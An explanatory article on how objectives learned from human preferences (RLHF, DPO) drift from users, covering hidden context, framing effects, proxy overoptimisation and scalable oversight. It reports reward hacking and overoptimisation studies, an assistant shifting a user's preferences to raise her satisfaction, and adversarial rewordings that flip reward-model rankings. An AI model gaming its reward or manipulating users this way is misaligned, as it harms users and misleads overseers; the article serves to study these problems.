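# Why AI objectives learned from preferences drift away from users over time, and how scalable oversight responds

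## How a person's preferences become an AI's objective

Preference learning means inferring an AI system's objective from people's choices, ratings or behaviour, instead of having an engineer specify it. Developers use it to train chat assistants, and many recommender systems work similarly, using clicks in place of ratings. The data come from one period and one setting. People keep changing after the data are collected, and the system's own behaviour can contribute to that change. Drift is the widening gap between a system's objective and what its users now prefer, whichever of the two has changed.

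*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice. Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. This is exactly the sort of request she wanted it to refuse, but both instructions are hers, so it is unclear which one the assistant should follow.

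Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training, soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. By that measure, the assistant should soothe her. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

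### Writing an objective and learning one

In both halves of the story, the assistant's behaviour depends on what its developers trained it to maximise. Most work in this area uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The objective is whatever training maximises, usually the expected total reward.

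*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate actions, rewards and policies. The thermostat can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and it might learn a policy of switching the heater on below 70 and off above. An engineer can write that reward in one line, but the number 70 is still somebody's preference, recorded at one point in time. If the people in the room come to prefer 66, the thermostat will still earn full reward for keeping the room near 70.

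Most of what people want is hard to write as a short formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. The paper's alternative was to learn the reward from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network fitted a reward function to these choices, and the learning system trained on the network's current estimate. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

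Training maximises a learned reward in the same way as a hand-written one, but the errors in a learned reward come from the choices used to fit it, so it is only as good and as recent as those choices. In the 2017 system, the choices were very recent because the network kept refitting the reward as new comparisons arrived. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the learning system from exploiting weaknesses in the estimated reward. Later methods for language models rely much more on comparisons that developers gather beforehand.

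### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people will prefer an output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out what became the standard method. OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

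About 40 contractors, known as labellers, first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking produces many comparisons, from six pairs for four answers to 36 pairs for nine.

To turn comparisons into scores, the developers assumed a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $a$ and $b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

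$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the prompt is Alice's order for a burger, with her earlier instruction above it in the conversation. Answer $a$ reminds her of what she asked for and suggests something healthier. Answer $b$ places the order. Suppose the half-trained reward model scores $a$ at 1.2 and $b$ at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the model predicts that labellers will pick $a$ 62 times in 100. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. The loss, which training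 tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picks $a$, the loss is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks $b$, the loss is $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$, and the correction is about 1.6 times as large, in the opposite direction. Over tens of thousands of rankings, the scores settle where the predicted proportions are as close as possible to the observed ones.

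The last step trains the language model itself, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward answers whose scores mean little. However, the penalty only keeps the policy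 close to an earlier model and does not keep it close to what the person wants.

The same paper gives the exact solution to this problem. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the total is 1. In the burger example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives answer $a$ 62% of the time, just as often as labellers chose it. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives $a$ 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 99.3%. At that last setting, users who prefer $b$ will almost always get $a$, even though the choice was a close call among labellers.

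Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. They rearranged it so that the reward of an answer can be calculated from how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

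RLHF worked well by the measure its designers chose. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as many rounds of training that mix imitation of good examples, preference methods, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Preferences matter most for questions that a program can't check, such as how firmly an assistant should hold Alice to her diet.

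### What the formula leaves out

The reward in the formula, $r(x,y)$, has two inputs, the prompt and the answer. It has no input for the date or the person judging, and it reflects the circumstances only if the prompt mentions them. Christiano and colleagues note that their version adds up the reward over a clip, which treats the viewer as indifferent even to when things happen within the clip.

This method relies on the static-preference assumption, which is that one unchanging reward function describes what a person wants. Formally, let $r_t$ be the reward function that governs a person's choices at time $t$. The assumption is that for any two times $s$ and $t$ and any prompt $x$, the difference $r_t(x,y) - r_s(x,y)$ is the same for every answer $y$. All the scores for a prompt may rise or fall together, as when a labeller in a bad mood rates everything lower, but the gap between any two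 answers' scores must stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that a shift common to all the answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the method doesn't need the scores themselves to stay constant.

The assumption allows a person's choices to vary from one time to the next. Someone who picks $a$ 62 times in 100 satisfies it, provided they still pick $a$ at that rate next year.

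Suppose Alice's preferences change. She supplies the comparisons herself, and in January she prefers the healthy answer to the burger nine times in ten. In June she prefers the burger nine times in ten, and the developers pool equal numbers of choices from the two months. January's choices imply a reward difference of about 2.2 in favour of the healthy answer, and June's imply the same difference in favour of the burger. The pooled fit is a difference of zero, so the model predicts that Alice is indifferent, though she had a strong preference in both months. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a paper on preference drift, observes that in a dataset without dates, real changes of preference look like errors in the labels. DPO fits the same formula to the same data, so it has the same vulnerability, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes. Carroll and colleagues add that feedback usually comes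 from many people at many times, so the fitted reward is a mixture whose trade-offs nobody chose. They also point out that ratings reflect a rater's beliefs, biases and passing temptations as well as preferences.

One fair defence of the standard method is that developers could add the missing information to the prompt, such as the date, Alice's past instructions, or even a note from her doctor. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a model infers the reward from a few recent examples of choices and so doesn't need retraining each time preferences shift. This seems likely to help with a good part of the problem. But in the burger example, the prompt already contained both of Alice's instructions, and the labeller who ranked $a$ above $b$ decided on her behalf, without knowing her, which one should take priority. Ouyang and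 colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were not the users who had written the prompts, could not see the setting in which an answer would be used, and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The assumption that one fixed function can represent people's preferences is often close enough. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. However, all the labellers worked on one project under the same instructions, and the researchers did not test them again a year later. A year probably makes little difference to how someone wants a bug fixed or an email shortened, but the assumption is less safe for questions about diet, health and politics. Developers do collect fresh comparisons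 and retrain, but each new model still treats preferences as fixed until the next round.

### Four sources of the gap

Four things can cause an assistant to do something its user does not want, and they need different remedies.

The objective may have been wrong from the start. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. In Alice's case, the labellers might have liked cheerful compliance, so the assistant orders the burger on the day she asked it to refuse. The objective hasn't changed, so this is not strictly drift, but Alice would have trouble telling the difference. More careful comparisons by the labellers would have prevented the error.

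A change of context is different, because the objective may have been right for the situations in the data. Perhaps Alice wants salad at home but would always have wanted the burger at a motorway service station at midnight, with nothing else open. Her preferences across both situations haven't changed, but the training data only covered her choices at home. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with offensive text, which does harm in a chatbot but is useful to someone building a filter for it. They first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the output. A better description of the situation would help in cases like these.

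No description of the situation will help if Alice herself has changed. She may have recovered, or she may have thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her food. She would now rank the answers the other way round in the same kitchen with the same menu, and only new evidence from her can reveal that.

Influence is a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened without the AI's actions, as when the assistant soothes Alice out of her worries. Carroll and colleagues make this precise by comparing her preferences with those she would have had if the system had done nothing. New evidence helps much less here. If the developers ask Alice again, she will truthfully say she is happy with the fast food, and an objective refitted to her answers will match her current preferences very well. But the gap closed because her preferences moved towards the system's objective. Some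 influence is welcome. People use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to be changed, so influence alone does not show that anything went wrong.

The assistant's log can look identical in these four cases, recording only that Alice asked for a burger. A developer who has only the log cannot know whether to rewrite the labelling instructions, add context to the prompt, ask Alice again, or look into what the assistant has been telling her.

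The people comparing answers may also be unable to tell which is better. Ouyang and colleagues note that people already find it hard to evaluate summaries of whole books directly. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, or cannot judge in sufficient quantity. Most proposals give AI help to the judge, the human or weaker model whose verdict supplies the training signal. This help most directly addresses objectives that are wrong from the start because a labeller missed faults that were hard to see and chose the worse answer. It is less clear how AI help would address a case where the labeller judged well in January but the user had changed her mind by June.

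## Objectives that fit only the situations they were learned in

When Alice told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, she didn't mention birthday parties, or days when she would otherwise have to skip a meal. She could have added those cases, but she would soon have thought of others. Objectives learned from comparisons have similar gaps, because labellers judge only the situations that developers show them. An assistant can therefore act against Alice's wishes even if she never changes her mind.

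### Why objectives are incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists call a contract complete if it sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would perfectly align the worker's incentives with the employer's goals, but people can rarely write one. They cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot observe. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

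Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. They cannot think of everything, more careful design takes more resources, and no known method can learn some of what people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The right action also depends on the setting. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the vase was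 sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community would expect, instead of systems with a fixed list of norms built in.

A current language model would probably steer around the vase, because it has learned how people behave from a lot of text. This knowledge fills gaps in an objective that most people would fill the same way. It helps less with questions only Alice can answer, such as whether she would count birthday cake as unhealthy food.

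Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can also make the rest worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from economics, in which a school pays teachers based on test scores. The teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary instead.

### Optimising part of what a person values

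Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this concern as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing together indefinitely. The person gives a machine a substitute objective, or proxy, that covers only some of the attributes.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue ($A$), quality of engagement ($B$), diversity of content ($C$) and community well-being ($D$). The designer's true utility and the resource limit are

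$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is just $A + B$. Suppose the site starts with $A$ and $B$ at 1 and $C$ and $D$ at 7, and that nothing can fall below 0. True utility is then 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement by lowering diversity and well-being, true utility at first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is then only 10, and the system can still increase it. Optimisation ends with $A$ and $B$ at about 7.1 and $C$ and $D$ at 0. The proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, while true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

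In general, as in the example, reducing an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources for one that it includes, so optimisation keeps reducing the omitted ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can push true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy covers, if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. (Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough; in the example, the floor at 0 limits the damage.

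The theorem assumes that the machine optimises its proxy to the limit. Developers can stop earlier, and in the example it would have been wise to stop at 5. The theorem is a good argument against optimising a fixed proxy indefinitely, but it doesn't show how soon a particular product will start causing harm.

The proxy in the example was a good choice at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which here is $1/(2A)$ for revenue and likewise for the others. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a designer who could include only two attributes should have picked revenue and engagement. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities all equal 0.1, and beyond that point diversity and well-being matter more. The proxy went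 out of date because the system changed the world, even though the designer's utility function stayed the same.

One remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person replace the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because the machine might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between two check-ins. In the worst case, the person's best move is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the machine is efficient, meaning it gives up omitted attributes only when the proxy benefits. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes then raises true utility as long as the world stays close to its present state, and the person can issue a new proxy before the world moves too far. If the machine can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated updates lead to the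 best possible outcome.

However, the person in this model sees the state of the world accurately and knows which attributes currently matter most. The machine must also move slowly enough for the updates to keep pace, and must not interfere with them. These conditions are hard to meet when someone supervises a system whose effects are difficult to see.

### Overoptimising a reward model

A reward model is also a proxy. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy's score but lowers the quality that people wanted. It is closely related to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting errors in its objective.

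Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

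For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants for a given proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. More data generally improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

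The KL penalty described in the previous section made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. The paper cautions that this may depend on its settings. It also reports that simple random noise in the proxy could not explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for the proxy would still improve the gold score, only more slowly. A fall suggests that optimisation selects answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

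The "true" quality in this experiment was itself a reward model's score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) instead tests a model trained for legal reasoning against correct answers. The model's proxy reward rose during training, while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

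A flawed proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation is likely to find. The problem persists in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

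More comparisons help, but more slowly than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks making things worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Collecting fresh feedback has limits too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller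 gains each time.

The gold model stayed fixed in both the 2022 and 2026 scaling experiments, so overoptimisation is a problem even for a user whose preferences don't change.

### The same answer in different words

Some of a reward model's errors can be found without training another model against it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether reward models keep their rankings when answers are reworded without changing their substance. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and located the words that most influenced its scores. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite the answers at those points without changing their meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times.

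On a dataset about harmless answers, the procedure reversed 41% of the correct rankings made by Skywork-Llama, a leading eight-billion-parameter reward model, and 53% of those made by Beaver, a model trained specifically for safety. On questions about factual truth, it reversed 63% for Skywork-Llama and 60% for Beaver. The procedure searched for rewordings that would fool the model, so these are worst-case rates, and an ordinary user's phrasing would fool it much less often. But worst cases matter for training, because optimisation is also a search for high scores.

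The same researchers also added a sentence to each answer. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the reward model correctly ranked "August 2, 1776" above "July 4, 1776". The ranking reversed when the correct answer carried a warning that it might be misleading and the wrong one a note that it was helpful and safe. Added sentences like these reversed 85% of Skywork-Llama's correct rankings on factual questions. The rewording results are stronger evidence, because a warning arguably changes an answer's substance and a human might reasonably take it into account.

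In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to score recordings of robots from 1 to 5 on how well the robots had completed a task. They kept the recordings the same and paraphrased only the instruction, for example changing "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They used ordinary paraphrases and did not search for ones that would cause problems. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any of them detected a change in meaning.

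When instructions were reworded only with synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 15% of cases. This rose to 30% when the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. A single paraphrase was much less likely to reverse the verdict on the original instruction, doing so in 4% and 10% of cases respectively. Newer models may do better, although Jeung and colleagues found that neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. A dedicated reward model trained on robot recordings with human-checked scores did better with only four billion parameters, giving contradictory scores to 3% to 9% of recordings. This suggests that better training can remove much of the instability, at least for a narrow task where people agree on what success looks like.

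### When the question shapes the preference

People's judgements also change with how a question is asked. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between two kinds of bet, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one, reversing their ranking. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling a ranking they already have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on this research to argue that every method of measuring preferences also helps to form them.

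Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first, although both groups were offered the same outcomes.

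Suppose developers fit a reward model to these choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers to the first wording imply that the certain option is better by 0.94, while answers to the second imply that it is worse by 1.27. Collecting more answers to either question would make its estimate more precise but wouldn't show which estimate to use.

People may have a real preference that the wording of a question distorts, in which case developers could ask in several ways and look for the answer that stays the same. Or people may have no settled preference until someone asks, in which case the reward model has nothing to recover. Each is probably true for some questions. Kanwal and Tran note that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Alice knows whether she likes olives, but she may have no view on how bluntly an assistant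 should remind her about her diet until a labelling screen shows her two versions side by side. A single reminder in the middle of dinner might produce a different view. An AI-written summary of the options would also frame the choice.

### Context that the model cannot see

Even a person with clear preferences can appear inconsistent to a model that lacks a relevant fact. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It might be who is judging, which instructions they followed, or the date.

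Suppose a person uses an assistant on a phone 60% of the time and at a desk 40% of the time. On the phone, they rank short answers above medium ones and medium above long. At the desk, they reverse this order. They are consistent in each setting, but the reward model's input doesn't include which setting a comparison came from. In the pooled data, short beats medium, short beats long, and medium beats long, each in 60% of comparisons.

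Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough evenly sampled comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

| Answer | Beats the other two, on average | Rank on phone (60%) | Rank at desk (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | Best | Worst |
| Medium | 50% | Middle | Middle |
| Long | 40% | Worst | Best |

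The reward model therefore scores short answers highest, and a policy that always answers briefly gives the worst possible answer in 40% of uses. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these proportions gives scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Optimisation strengthens the preference for short answers, so if the starting model produced each length equally often, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce short answers about 93% of the time.

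A medium answer might have been a better compromise, but the comparisons cannot show whether it would have been. Suppose the ideal length is worth 10 to the person and the worst length is worth 0. If a medium answer is worth 8, always giving medium answers yields an average of 8, against 6 for short ones. If a medium answer is worth only 2, short answers are better. The person would make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

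They also give a higher-stakes example, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers. 80% of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most customers gain slightly, but those who needed the money lose a great deal. The comparisons record how many people preferred each answer but not how much it mattered to them.

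A test of the effect on real data used a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard applied. The model was then tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. However, the harmlessness model was no use for ordinary questions, because it picked the more helpful answer only about half the time.

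The paper's partial remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that a missing fact matters. In the device example, this should produce wide ranges for short and long answers and a narrow one for medium answers, so a cautious policy would choose medium. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the jailbreak rate from 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This limits the damage but doesn't supply the missing fact, such as whether the person is on the phone.

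### Would more context solve the problem?

If the problem is a missing fact, developers can add it. If the prompt named the device, the model could learn both rankings and give the best answer every time. This is often the right solution when someone knows which fact matters and can record it, but in many cases nobody does. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues mention labellers who interpret the same instructions differently, perhaps without realising it.

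*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* infers the reward from a few recent choices. Developers don't have to name the missing fact, because its effects should show up in those choices. But the paper found that choices alone were not enough for people who differed from those in the training data. In a simulation, the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, dropped from 92.5% on familiar kinds of people to 69.4% on unfamiliar ones.

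The paper's solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. It uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the person picks $a$ and $-1$ if they pick $b$, and let $t$ be the time taken, in the model's units. Then

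$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

In the earlier burger example, the difference in reward was 0.5, and labellers picked $a$ 62% of the time. The average of $z$ and the average time are then both 0.245, so the formula gives the correct difference of 0.5. If the difference were 2, labellers would pick $a$ 88% of the time, and their average time would be 0.19. The average of $z$ would be 0.76, and the formula would give 2.

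Response times make the reward identifiable for this kind of model, meaning that enough data would determine a single answer. The paper presents the failure without them as a basic limit of binary choices, but its proof covers only a simplified transformer. That transformer converts average choices into rewards with one fixed linear rule, while the true relationship is curved; dividing by the response time makes it linear. Choices do carry information about the strength of a preference, as the rise from 62% to 88% shows, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can recover it given enough varied comparisons. The practical benefit of response times may be that a model can learn more from a few examples.

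In the simulation, they raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people from 69.4% to 87.5%, with a slight loss on familiar ones. The gain was smaller with real data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 16 example choices, accuracy on new participants rose from 63.1% to 70.5%, and with four, it rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

The guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features already available to the model and that response times follow the psychological model. The proof also averages response times over many people who share the same preferences. The paper acknowledges that response times may be difficult to collect in practice. With chatbots, they would also depend on how long the answers took to read, which is a particular problem when the preference being learned is about answer length.

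The examples also have to come from the right situation. If the assistant learns from 16 choices that mix phone and desk use, it will again conclude that short answers are best. If Alice made all 16 at her kitchen table, the assistant can learn little from them about what she wants at a motorway service station at midnight, however carefully it timed them.

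## Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant for salad at lunch every day from January to May, then asks for a burger on June 1. The setting and menu are the same, so a change of context doesn't explain the order. Whether the assistant should revise its objective depends on why she chose differently.

### Why the same person answers differently

Alice may have changed her order because she learned something. If her doctor tells her that her cholesterol is back to normal, she may want the burger even though she cares about her health as much as before. An objective that scores meals directly would then have to change, but one that scores outcomes, such as her health, could stay the same. The assistant would only need to update its estimate of how a burger affects her. If the clinic had mixed up her results with another patient's, the assistant should help correct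 the error, because her new order rests on a false belief.

Her tastes or values may have changed instead, so that she now cares more about enjoying her food. Then the objective itself is out of date, and there is no false belief to correct.

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. Suppose a burger brings Alice enjoyment worth 6 when she eats it and later does her health 10 worth of harm, and that she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. Days in advance, the burger is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 10 = -2$, so she plans to refuse it. At lunch it is worth $6 - 0.5 \times 10 = 1$, so she orders it. Nothing about her has changed, and she will probably do the same next week. An objective fitted to her plans will favour salad, and one fitted to her lunchtime orders will favour burgers. The data should therefore record how far ahead she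 made each choice, although this won't settle which choice the AI should follow.

The order could also be random. Alice may have been distracted, or the two meals may have seemed about equally good that day. In this case the objective should stay the same, and the developers should average over many choices.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

*Moral Change or Noise?*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, measured how often people reverse themselves on a serious moral question. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient: child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, chance of rejecting the organ, expected working hours, obesity, past drinking and past violent crimes.

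The researchers invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest of these, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four facts favoured each.

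The first measure, response stability, is the share of viewings in which a participant gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the participant saw the comparison}}.$$

Someone who sees a comparison ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, and was lower for the two easiest comparisons than for the others. The participants were much more consistent than someone answering by coin toss, whose instability would average about 38% over ten viewings because stability is the share of whichever answer comes up more often.

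Model stability is meant to detect changes in how a person decides. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in a session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

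If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.7. Noise also lowers this measure, because models fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will differ even if the person's values stay the same.

Participants reversed themselves more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they relied on more of the facts, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability is more than random noise. But noise would also produce the first of these patterns, since the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more reversals between options with similar rewards, even if those rewards never change.

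The timing of the changes is better evidence. Agreement between a participant's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1). Constant noise would reduce agreement equally whether sessions were two or eight days apart, so something about the participants seems to have changed, though not by much.

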